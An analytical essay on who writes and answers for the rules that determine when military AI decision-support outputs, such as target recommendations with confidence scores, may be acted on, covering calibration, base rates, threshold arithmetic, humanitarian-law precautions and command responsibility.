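# Who sets the rules for acting on military AI decision-support outputs

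## What decision-validity rules are and who has a hand in them

Military AI decision-support systems are software that analyses data and offers assessments or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces use them to sort sensor feeds, nominate and rank targets, propose courses of action and estimate the damage after an attack. Decision-validity rules set the conditions an output must meet before it can be a reason to act. They cover how confident the system must be, how old its data may be, what somebody has to check first and who may approve. The officials who buy the systems, the companies that build them, the commanders who use them and the lawyers who review them all have some claim to write these rules.

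A scenario in a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, shows why it matters who writes the rules. At 0247 an Australian commander in a coalition operation receives a recommendation to strike, displayed with a confidence of 0.94. An ally supplied the model, and the ally's intelligence staff, none of whom the commander has met, spent sixteen hours studying the target's habits. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The commander asks the legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, then puts an improvised question to the ally's intelligence staff. The commander authorises the strike, which goes well, but keeps thinking about it for six months.

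For 0.94 to be enough, somebody must have set a minimum for this kind of target in this kind of place. Somebody must also have decided how recent the last observation has to be, what besides the model must confirm the identification, and whether an Australian officer may approve on an ally's evidence. Published Australian doctrine has no such standard for AI-derived recommendations, according to The Cove. In practice, Australian commanders deployed with allies work to whichever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool, so whatever rule applied at 0247 came with the software.

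A classifier's confidence score is also less informative than it looks. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, explains that a final step in an image classifier, called softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into figures between 0 and 1. Users can read these as the probability that a type of target is in the picture, but only as far as new pictures resemble the training pictures. A classifier that learned from exposed vehicles in summer is likely to make mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter, and its scores may not fall when it does. The match between scores and how often the outputs are right is called calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 0.94 that an object is a tank does not mean there is a 94% probability that attacking it is lawful. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said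 at a panel, recorded in Woodcock's *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (2023), that an algorithm's output is only ever a technical proxy that supports a legal judgement. How high the minimum score ought to be depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts how it will develop or recommends an action, and a person then interprets the output and decides whether to act on it. According to Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support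 system does harm only if somebody believes it and acts.

The line can be thin in practice. The American Patriot missile system, Blanchard and Bruun's example, has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to engage and an "auto-fire" mode in which the system engages by itself, so changing a setting changes its category. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, found no single clean definition of decision support in the literature and instead describe the systems by six functions. The systems ingest data, generate insights for particular users, let those users build their own displays and workflows, share a common body of knowledge, exchange data directly with other military systems, and automate steps that carry out a decision. The last function brings the categories closest together. After a person approves, the US Army's Maven Smart System itself sends the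 target information and fire orders to artillery units. Maven remains decision support because of that approval, whose value depends largely on the rule under which the person gives it.

In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets from AI that controls it. The article also quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces used AI to help deliver over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages roughly one target every three minutes. Many staffs work in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone had for a decision, but it does suggest that "a human approved it" can mean anything from hours of scrutiny to a glance.

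### Where outputs enter the targeting cycle

Military doctrines divide targeting differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. Commanders set the goals; staffs identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the third phase, while decision-support systems are already used, or soon will be, in the last three. These systems nominate people or objects whose data resemble those of known targets, track targets, suggest which available weapon suits each one, and help to assess the damage. Using them to set goals is still mostly an aspiration. The phases also overlap and loop back, so the output of one assessment may become the basis for the next nomination.

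For targets that turn up during an operation, US forces use a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planned targeting runs 24 to 96 hours ahead, and Lowrance and colleagues point out that a mobile vehicle has probably moved in that time. Data age therefore needs a rule as much as confidence does, and the limit must depend on the target, since one that suits a bridge would be reckless for a missile launcher.

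A confidence threshold also does not suit every kind of output. A staff officer can in principle check whether a classifier correctly identified an object as an enemy vehicle, and engineers can retrain the model if it was wrong. *From Reliability to Fit*, a paper published by the US Army War College, contrasts this with generative AI that helps to analyse intelligence and plan operations, where trust is a different problem. A score of 0.94 has no clear meaning for a plan. Rules for such outputs have to cover other things, such as where the data came from and who must challenge the reasoning.

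Lowrance and colleagues wrote out one decision-validity rule in full, and it shows how many people can have a hand in a single rule. Their controller takes two inputs, the model's confidence in a detection and the commander's tolerance for risk, which the commander sets on a dial. It sorts each input into low, moderate or high, and each of the nine combinations prescribes how much people must check. When both inputs are low, a person verifies the output of every stage. When both are high, the software runs every stage except the last, in which an officer validates the target and authorises the attack.

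The categories overlap, which is why engineers call the technique fuzzy logic. In the paper's example, a dial setting of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, and a confidence of 66 as half moderate and half high. Four of the nine combinations then apply, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The controller averages the levels of checking that these four prescribe, on a scale from 0 (minimum) to 1 (maximum). If the result is below 0.25, the target takes the route with the fewest human checks. If it is above 0.75, the target takes the route with the most.

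The commander turns the dial, but the designer has already decided that 33 counts as half low, what each of the nine combinations requires and where the cut-offs lie. Lowrance and colleagues chose a dial because they thought commanders would not find it intuitive to translate risk into a confidence threshold. That seems right, but the dial also means that the commander expresses a preference whose meaning someone else has fixed. The design exists only on paper, and the team left experiments for later.

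### Won Yi's argument that architecture has become authority

Won Yi's essay *The Kill Chain Has a Thinking Problem* (June 2026) makes the broadest claim about such settings. Yi is a former South Korean army officer in Berlin who works on mission software, command architecture and decision validity, so he has a professional interest in the kind of product the essay calls for. In his view, the weak point of modern targeting is the moment when information becomes a valid basis for action, not the range of sensors or the flow of data.

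His central observation is that valid inputs can conflict. For example, a drone's video feed drops while its telemetry stays active. An electronic-warfare system reports that it has had its effect, but no headquarters has confirmed who has authority over the next step. A model predicts where a target will move, but the rules of engagement (the orders that state when and how forces may use force) still require positive identification. Officers who have time resolve such conflicts by talking to each other or referring them to superiors. When there are only seconds to act, software that fuses everything into one clean picture resolves them instead, usually without showing which obligation was set aside.

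Yi concludes from this that apparently technical settings now determine what a commander can still check and what disappears from view before the commander can intervene. These include limits on the age of data, confidence windows, arbitration logic (how software chooses between conflicting inputs) and protocols for handing over authority. "Architecture, in other words, has become decision authority," he writes. He wants a software layer that shows when the basis for a decision has degraded, keeps conflicting inputs visible and identifies who should act next. He adds that whoever defines the logic of that layer first "will define modern command".

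Yi names no exercise and gives no measurements, so his account of how fusion software behaves rests on his own experience, but other work supports the core of it. Blanchard and Bruun note that these systems can require decisions about targeting, such as generalised types of target, during design and development, long before deployment. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the panel that Woodcock recorded, listed questions that militaries have yet to answer, including what level of accuracy is enough and whether false positives count as collateral damage. She warned that designers will have to answer these questions if nobody else does.

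Companies are already offering to maintain decision-validity rules. *Decision State*, a pitch from the software firm Camgian, describes a "Decision Logic" layer that would maintain a governed record of, among other things, "what is permitted". A 2026 opinion piece in Breaking Defense proposes a model of command in which authority is "a continuously engineered property of the system".

The word "first" is the doubtful part of Yi's claim. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) recount in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that its operators later used it for targeting, so whoever defined its original logic did not determine what it became. Early choices about software tend to last, but users change how a system works, and the power to revise a rule may matter more than having written the first version.

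### Who holds which lever

The procurer is the ministry or programme office that specifies, buys and accepts a system, and it can refuse to buy. Assaad and Dorsey want states to use that power to make companies demonstrate legal compliance as a condition of purchase. A requirement that the software display the age of its data, for instance, is easiest to impose before the procurer signs the contract.

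The developer builds the model or platform, and so determines what the confidence score measures and how far anyone can trust it. Integrators connect models, data and interfaces into the system that a unit uses, and they influence the rules by deciding which options the user gets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palantir's MetaConstellation, a platform that combines data from satellites, radars and other sources, can, by the company's account, notify operators when conditions they have defined are met. Operators can build those conditions only from the elements the platform provides. One company may be both developer and integrator.

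Commanders control how their forces use decision-support systems. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised them to set the time, place and context in which their forces may use a system, and to prepare those forces to adapt its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Orders are the natural way to do this, and CISAC's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* proposes using rules of engagement. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) questions whether rules of engagement would be enough on their own, and recommends more flexible directives written for AI and for the particular context.

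Legal reviewers influence the rules through their findings on lawfulness. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a reviewer who examines a system before it enters service can object while there is still time to change it. A lawyer who advises on a particular attack can change far less. At 0247 the legal officer could advise against the strike but could not alter the threshold that had put it on the screen.

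### Two questions that people run together

"Who is in charge of the rule?" can mean two things. The implementation question is who writes the decision-validity rules, builds them into software and procedure, tests them and may change them. The command-responsibility question is who answers, in law and within the chain of command, for an action based on an output. This second question is broader than the legal doctrine of command responsibility, which concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes.

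Organisations settle the implementation question in advance and can share the work among themselves. In the Australian scenario, an ally's programme office, one or more companies and the ally's intelligence staff may all have shaped the rule behind the 0.94. The command-responsibility question concerns individuals and arises after the act, and the Australian commander answers to Australian law regardless of who built the tool. According to Assaad and Dorsey, states and commanders cannot outsource their legal duties to technology. Filler (2026) argues in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that an audit trail supplies the evidence for holding a commander to account and does not absolve anyone.

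Commanders can therefore answer for a strike without having written every rule behind it, and a company does not become answerable for the strike just by writing the threshold. Commanders have always answered for more than they personally control. *Command Responsibility* (2021) bases their responsibility on a leader's broader control of operations, since no commander directly controls each engagement. Still, the question of who writes the rules is partly connected to the question of who answers for the strike. Filler holds that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons, and that nobody may ethically or legally use a system they cannot reliably understand in its context. A commander who cannot find out what a threshold assumes will struggle to meet that standard, so whoever writes the rule owes the commander an explanation of it.

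Setting decision-validity rules is still partly a command problem, although Yi's essay says the matter "is no longer a command theory problem" but an implementation problem. Implementation does matter, because doctrine that asks for "appropriate" human judgement does nothing in a ninety-second window unless someone has turned it into a setting or a drill. But Yi's own examples also call for command decisions. When a track is about to be lost and the rules of engagement still require positive identification, facts about the software can't settle which should give way. Someone has to decide how much risk of hitting the wrong person is acceptable to avoid losing the right one, and that is a command decision even if an engineer types it in. Yi's proposed layer would also identify who should act next, which it can do only if someone with the power to delegate authority has already delegated it.

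Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, considers whether people can authorise the actions of autonomous systems beforehand, through a prior contract that covers a future context, when events will move too fast for them to intervene. If they can, writing the rule is an act of command performed in advance. The same reasoning applies to decision support, except that a person still decides whether to act on the output and may have grounds to depart from the rule. According to Breaking Defense (2019), General Robert Brown, who oversaw hundreds of exercises and simulations as head of US Army Pacific, told an audience that year that analytics might make up 75 per cent of a decision when a commander is confident in the data, and he called the rest art. How large the share of analytics should be in a given decision is a question of command theory, and implementing a rule only fixes someone's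 answer in advance.

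## How an action threshold is calculated and whose judgement each part needs

An action threshold is the probability at which an output counts as good enough for the next step, such as firing. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a simple way to calculate one. Suppose that acting on a correct output gains an amount B, that acting on a wrong one costs an amount C, and that holding back gains and costs nothing. If the output is right with probability p, the expected value of acting is pB − (1 − p)C. That is above zero only when

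p > C / (B + C).

Only the ratio of C to B matters. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 9/10, and the 0.94 that the Australian commander saw at 0247 is enough. If a wrong strike is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, and 0.94 falls short. A decision to strike also implies a limit on the ratio. Since 0.94/0.06 is about 15.7, an officer who takes 0.94 at face value and acts on it is implicitly treating a wrong strike as at most about 15.7 times as bad as a correct one is good.

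In practice, holding back is rarely neutral. If a missile launcher will fire on a town unless someone destroys it, the lives saved belong in B, which lowers the threshold. Waiting can also be valuable, because another look may settle whether the target is genuine. Take B as 1, C as 9 and p as 0.94, so that striking now has an expected value of 0.94 − 0.54 = 0.40. Suppose a second drone pass would settle the question for certain, but the target might escape in the meantime. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.94 times the chance that the target stays, which is better than striking now unless the chance of escape exceeds about 57%. A score above the threshold therefore means that striking is better than doing nothing, but not necessarily better than checking again. Slowing down to allow "tactical patience" is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties, according to *Decisions, Decisions,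 Decisions*, a report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which published it with its own observations.

### When a score of 0.94 means 94%

The officer can use the system's score as the probability in the formula only if the score is calibrated. Testers check this by grouping outputs with similar scores and counting how many were right. Of 1,000 detections with scores of about 0.94, about 940 should be correct. If only 800 are, the officer should treat a score of 0.94 as a probability of 0.80. The formula then supports a strike only if the harm of a wrong strike is less than four times the benefit of a correct one.

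A calibration result holds for conditions like those of the test. Even subtle differences in how sensors collect the data can cause errors. The ICRC report cites a US Air Force targeting algorithm whose success rate was supposed to be 90% but was actually closer to 25%. If 25% was the share of its identifications that were right, acting on one would make sense only if the harm from a mistake were less than a third of the benefit from a success, and it is hard to think of a strike for which that is true.

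Keeping the result up to date is also difficult. In an interview for the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), Klonowska described engineers who work alongside commanders and constantly change the interface, the data and the models. In Klonowska's view, the updated systems usually cannot be adequately tested, and in war it takes time to find out whether a targeting system is making mistakes. Nobody can calculate calibration until they know which outputs were right. A calibration figure should therefore come with the software version, the place and the date, and a decision-validity rule should state which changes cancel it.

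### Why a good test result may not travel

The base rate is the share of true cases among all the objects that a system examines. When it is lower, a flag is less likely to be right, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. For example, a classifier that finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest might examine 10,000 vehicles. If 1 in 100 is a missile launcher, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 launchers and 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so only about 48% of its flags are right. If 1 in 10 is a launcher, about 91% are right.

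| Launchers among the 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harm ratio (C/B) below which a flag alone justifies a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 90 |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 100 | 8.3% | 0.09 |

Launchers are rare and developers need plenty of examples, so half the vehicles in a test set may well be launchers. A developer could then truthfully report that 99% of the system's flags were right. In a province where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, only about half of the same system's flags would be right.

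A calibrated confidence score also depends on how common launchers were in the test set. The correction is easy to make using odds. A score of 0.94 is equivalent to odds of about 15.7 to 1. If half the vehicles in the test set were launchers, and the new theatre has nine other vehicles for every launcher, the odds fall to 15.7/9, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.64. With 99 other vehicles for every launcher, the probability falls to 0.14. This calculation assumes that launchers and other vehicles look as they did in the test, but an enemy using decoys and camouflage will try to change how they look.

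The base rate also varies within a country. It rises when a unit points its sensors at a suspected launch site and falls when it scans a whole road network. Intelligence staff will seldom know the rate exactly, and CSET notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on friendly forces. If staff can only estimate that between 1 in 50 and 1 in 10 vehicles are launchers, then between 65% and 91% of flags will be correct. A planner who chooses which end of that range to use is also deciding how much risk to accept.

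### Facts, values and legal limits

Developers and testers should measure error rates, since they have the model, the test data and the correct answers. Intelligence staff should estimate base rates, since they know what is in the area and how the enemy behaves. Neither group has special standing to set the ratio between the harm of killing a family in a lorry and the benefit of destroying a launcher. That ratio depends on what a state is fighting for and what it will risk, so political leaders should set its bounds and commanders should apply it to the operation.

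Error rates also involve a judgement, because they depend on where the developer sets the classifier's internal cut-off. Lowering it finds more launchers but also flags more lorries. Suppose the model then finds 98% of launchers and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. If 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the share of flags that are correct drops from 48% to about 17%. Someone who most fears missing a launcher might prefer that setting, but this is a judgement about harms rather than engineering. Developers should therefore give the buyer's side the error rates at a range of cut-offs, so that it can choose.

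Software can also change how harms are weighed during use. Holland Michel expects that a threat-assessment tool could adjust its own threshold to the time of day or how close friendly forces are. A lower threshold near friendly troops moves risk from soldiers to civilians. A commander may have good reasons for that, within the law, but the commander should make that decision and know when the software is adjusting the threshold.

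C also has a factual part that is easy to undercount. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, points out that the law requires parties to anticipate foreseeable harm to civilian infrastructure, including indirect and cumulative effects. If a strike cuts the power to a water-pumping station, the people who later fall ill as a result belong in C. Engineers and civilian-harm analysts can estimate how many there will be, but commanders must again decide how heavily to count them.

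Some legal limits can't be treated as costs and weighed against a benefit. A system may correctly detect an enemy soldier who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture). The ICRC report notes that killing that soldier may be illegal even though the output is right, and no value of B changes this. Within such limits, the law seldom provides a number. *The law of targeting's mechanisation and objectivisation* describes targeting law as relatively indeterminate, with a "reasonable commander" standard that gives those who apply it significant leeway. A lawyer can often say that a proposed threshold is too low, but can't derive the right one from the treaty.

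### The objection to turning legal judgement into numbers

Some lawyers object to calculating a threshold at all, especially for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Dorsey's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which the United States and some allies have used. Planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, and if the estimate is below the cut-off, a commander may authorise the strike without higher approval. Dorsey argues that this sets a fixed benchmark where the law requires an assessment of each case, and that AI will entrench the practice by producing estimates at greater speed and scale. Commanders may also stay close to an early estimate when new information suggests a different one. Dorsey's later article, *The erosion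 of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), warns that over-reliance on computational models could normalise civilian harm.

Others see a problem in the kind of reasoning these systems use. Anna Greipl writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that users may overlook how far the systems' probabilistic logic differs from human normative reasoning. A probability describes how often something is the case, while a legal judgement is about what a person may do and has to come with reasons. Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), examines attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness in software and to use confidence scores to increase users' trust in AI output. In *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched*, an interview with Klonowska, Cakmak (2025) writes that legal scholars need to engage with developers if the systems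 are to reflect legal principles.

Greipl gives the example of a system that uses the way people walk to identify threats. It may mark a disabled civilian as a threat because few people in the training data moved like that. A higher threshold would not reliably prevent this error, because the score is based on a mistaken assumption about what a threat looks like.

Lawyers have argued about this for longer. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) surveys the view that probability theory can explain the standards for legal decisions, and discusses difficulties with it, including the gatecrasher paradox. In the usual version, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The probability that any one spectator is a gatecrasher is 0.501, yet hardly anyone thinks a court should find against a spectator picked at random. Similarly, if 95 of every 100 men of fighting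 age in a district belong to an armed group, the formula with a threshold of 0.90 would approve an attack on the next man to walk past, about whom nobody knows anything. I think this is a decisive reason not to use the formula alone. Base rates are indispensable for interpreting evidence about a person, but a rule must separately require such evidence.

The reply to the objectors is that a threshold operates even if nobody states it. An officer who would strike at a confidence score of 0.94 but not at 0.60 has a threshold between the two. If a unit writes none down, each officer will apply their own, on top of whatever cut-off the developer set for showing detections on the screen. Oktenli's opinion piece *Military AI confidence you cannot see* calls the way a machine's confidence reaches a person "a decision about who holds authority", one that the builders make in advance. If a threshold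 exists only in an officer's habits or a developer's default settings, nobody can review or correct it.

This reply works well for questions of fact, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. It works badly for proportionality, because two commanders can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the harm would be excessive. No later observation will show which of them was right, so there is nothing to calibrate against. Error rates and thresholds are therefore possible for estimates that feed the judgement, such as the number of people in a building, but not for the judgement itself. The ICRC similarly treats computer outputs as aids to legal judgement and never as substitutes for it.

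In *Problems with Probability*, a study of AI in civil disputes, Casey and Niblett (2025) find no obviously correct way to convert a probability into a yes-or-no legal decision. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) proposes sorting legal requirements into normative, doctrinal, evidential and technical ones and turning them into design obligations that engineers can test, but finds that current techniques fail at tasks that need discretion and justifiable reasoning. For targeting, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* combines knowledge-driven reasoning, which people can inspect, with data-driven methods that adapt better to a changing battlefield. This combination at least keeps the legal tests visible.

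Dorsey's worry about written numbers still applies despite the reply. On paper, the casualty cut-off determines who must approve a strike, but a tired staff might come to read it as the number of acceptable deaths. Wording a threshold as "nobody may proceed below 0.95" can reduce that danger because the legal judgement clearly remains to be made, whereas "strikes are approved above 0.95" makes it seem already made.

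### What a single score leaves out

An attack depends on several conditions: the vehicle must be a launcher, it must still be there, and the crew must not have surrendered. If each has a probability of 0.94 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 0.83. Stefaniak and Urbaniak discuss the courtroom version of this problem as the "difficulty about conjunction". A rule that requires "0.90 confidence" must therefore specify whether 0.90 applies to each condition or to all of them together.

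An action threshold can imply a limit on the age of the data, once someone estimates how quickly targets move. Suppose intelligence staff estimate that half of all launchers leave a position within an hour, at a steady rate. If a detection has a calibrated score of 0.94, the probability that a launcher is still at those coordinates falls below a threshold of 0.90 in just under four minutes, and below a threshold of 0.80 in about fourteen. The classifier's score stays at 0.94 because it applies only to the moment the picture was taken. Somebody has to add the rate of movement, and revise it when the enemy changes its routine.

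Provenance, meaning where the data came from and what happened to them on the way, is harder to express as a probability. Just Security's *Biases in Military AI* observes that an infrared satellite feed contains no information about colour, which matters if colour distinguishes a civilian vehicle from a military one. Some of the worst gaps are in data that never reached the system. When US forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had not loaded a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, and the ICRC report counts this among the causes of the misidentification. The remedy there is a checklist item assigned to a named person, because a stricter confidence threshold would not have loaded the list.

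Whether two sources are independent can matter more than either one's score. In the province where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a flag from the classifier described above is right about 48% of the time. If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent errors also flags the vehicle, the probability rises to almost 99%. If the second flag comes from another program that analysed the same video and makes the same mistakes, the probability stays at 48%. A display may show two confirmations in both cases, and only people who know how the integrator connected the feeds can tell them apart. A rule that requires "two sources" therefore has to define what counts as a separate source, and the integrator has to document how the feeds are connected.

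Requirements such as a check against the list of protected sites have to be separate conditions, each of which an output must meet. If identification, freshness and corroboration were weighted into one overall score instead, strength in one could make up for failure in another, and a very clear picture could offset a missing check against the list. Separate conditions can conflict, as in Yi's case of the vanishing track and the missing positive identification, so the rule also needs an order of precedence or the name of an officer whom the software must call.

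## What commanders, developers and officials answer for in law

An officer who approves an attack has legal duties of their own, no matter who wrote the rule that put the target on the screen. Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept its basic principles on attacks as customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have signed.

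### Duties of those who plan or decide on an attack

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and the dispute about quantifying that judgement does not change who must make it. Precaution matters most for decision-validity rules. Under Article 57 of the protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

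"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A commander with ninety seconds can check less than one with a day, but Article 57 also covers planners, who often decide how much time the commander will have. If the planners could safely have allowed ten minutes, a five-minute check was feasible.

Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The protocol gives no figure for how much doubt triggers these rules. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its law-of-war manual in 2023.

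The presumption sets a minimum for any action threshold, even without giving a figure. Where missile launchers are very rare, most vehicles a classifier flags as launchers are something else. Weighing harms against benefits could still favour striking a flagged vehicle if a launcher threatened a whole town. The presumption forbids that strike, because nobody could reasonably believe from the flag alone that the vehicle was a launcher.

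### How far a reasonable commander may rely on an output

Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, trace the idea to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. A tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he had judged honestly on what he knew. In 2003 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal set a more objective test for proportionality in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. The test was whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

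A commander can therefore be wrong without breaking the law. States and experts still dispute how far the commander's belief may rest on software, though Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may use automated tools to inform legal judgements, within limits. On the ICRC's fairly strict view, a commander who relies on one output alone to decide that an object is a lawful target has probably not met the duty to assess information from all available sources. On that view, the Australian commander at 0247 could not have acted on the 0.94 alone. The sixteen hours that the ally's intelligence staff spent on the target could have supplied the other information needed, provided they were not just reading the same model's outputs.

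Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander has a duty to stop using a system as soon as reasonable doubt about its reliability becomes apparent, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. This duty is demanding for an officer in the field, who sees only some of the system's errors and often learns of them late.

Judging a commander by what other commanders would do also requires other commanders who know the system. Roff (2022) argues that training must cover the circumstances, environments and levels of risk in which forces may use a system, and must be widespread enough for peers to judge whether a colleague acted reasonably. The US-led Political Declaration on military AI requires "appropriate care" from commanders. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean conscious decisions about a particular context, informed by how the system works,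 the user's training on it, the target, the surroundings and the law. A comparison of national positions in The Cove finds that all of them rest on the reasonable-commander test but differ on procedure, training and audit.

Because the test depends on available information, a commander who was never told that a model was poorly calibrated may have acted reasonably, while one who received the test report and ignored it did not. The duty to verify limits how far commanders can rely on not having been told. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, make a similar point about superiors, who must seek out reasonably available information and may not simply accept assurances. A programme office that attaches error rates to every output therefore gives commanders a better basis for their decisions, but also increases what they can be held responsible for.

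### Three meanings of command responsibility

People use "command responsibility" to mean a commander's own liability for an attack, a superior's liability for crimes committed by subordinates, or accountability within the military. Lawyers normally use the term only for a superior's liability for subordinates' crimes.

A commander's own liability follows the ordinary rules of criminal law. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person who orders a war crime is liable along with those who carry it out. Two war crimes matter most for targeting: intentionally directing an attack against civilians, and launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The prosecutor must prove what the commander intended and knew.

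A superior's liability rests on a failure to control others. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I obliges commanders to prevent, suppress and report breaches by people under their command, and Article 86 makes superiors answerable if they fail to act. Article 28 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's version for military commanders. A prosecutor must prove that:

1. the accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces;
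2. those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
3. the crime resulted from the accused's failure to control them properly;
4. the accused knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it; and
5. the accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

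The ICC's "should have known" standard is easier to prove than the one in Article 86, which requires that superiors had information that should have enabled them to recognise the crime. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the ICC's wording deliberately broader. Scharf and Bazzy treat it as a negligence standard, which is unusual in a body of law that mostly punishes intent.

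Accountability within the service does not require a crime. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. The navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could act properly without her. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military's investigation found that personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but concluded that there had been no war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced a criminal trial.

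### An honest error under a bad rule

The launcher classifier described earlier produced flags that were right 99% of the time in testing but are right only about half the time in a province with few launchers. Suppose a programme office relies on the 99% figure and adopts a rule that a flag and a brief look at the video are enough to justify a strike. An officer follows the rule, and the strike kills a family in a lorry.

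An international prosecutor would probably have nobody to charge, although several people did their jobs badly. The officer believed the lorry was a launcher and so did not intend to attack civilians. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes liability when it negates the required state of mind. Because the officer committed no crime, the officer's superior is not liable for one, however poor the supervision was. The testers reported a true figure and knew nothing about the strike. The officials who wrote the rule should have found out how common launchers were, but carelessness in drafting a procedure is not a war crime. Article 28's lower standard does not apply to them either, because it covers only superiors whose forces have committed crimes.

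But a prosecutor could argue recklessness if the officer had kept approving strikes after seeing a week of results in which half the flags were lorries. The judges in Galić accepted recklessness as sufficient for wilfully attacking civilians. The Rome Statute generally sets a higher standard. Under national military law, neglect can be enough, as it is for dereliction of duty in the US military code. Scharf and Bazzy observe that if a system has changed since the attack, investigators may struggle to reconstruct how it worked at the time.

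Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders would be liable for failing to test, monitor or restrain them. But Article 28 concerns crimes that subordinates commit, and software cannot commit any without intent, which Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks. Their proposal would therefore in effect create an offence of negligent deployment. There may be a good case for such an offence, but states would have to legislate for it, because criminal courts are not supposed to punish people under rules made after the act.

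Other scholars favour strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty mind. Some base it on extended joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that holds members of a common criminal plan liable for further crimes that were foreseeable consequences of the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine requires foreseeability, that the ICC has never applied it and that the tribunal for Cambodia rejected it. The doctrine also does not cover running a targeting staff, because that is not a criminal plan.

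### Developers, integrators and procurement officials

Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each controls a layer of the system. That stretches the doctrine of command responsibility a long way, because the doctrine requires effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. A programmer can neither give orders to soldiers nor discipline them.

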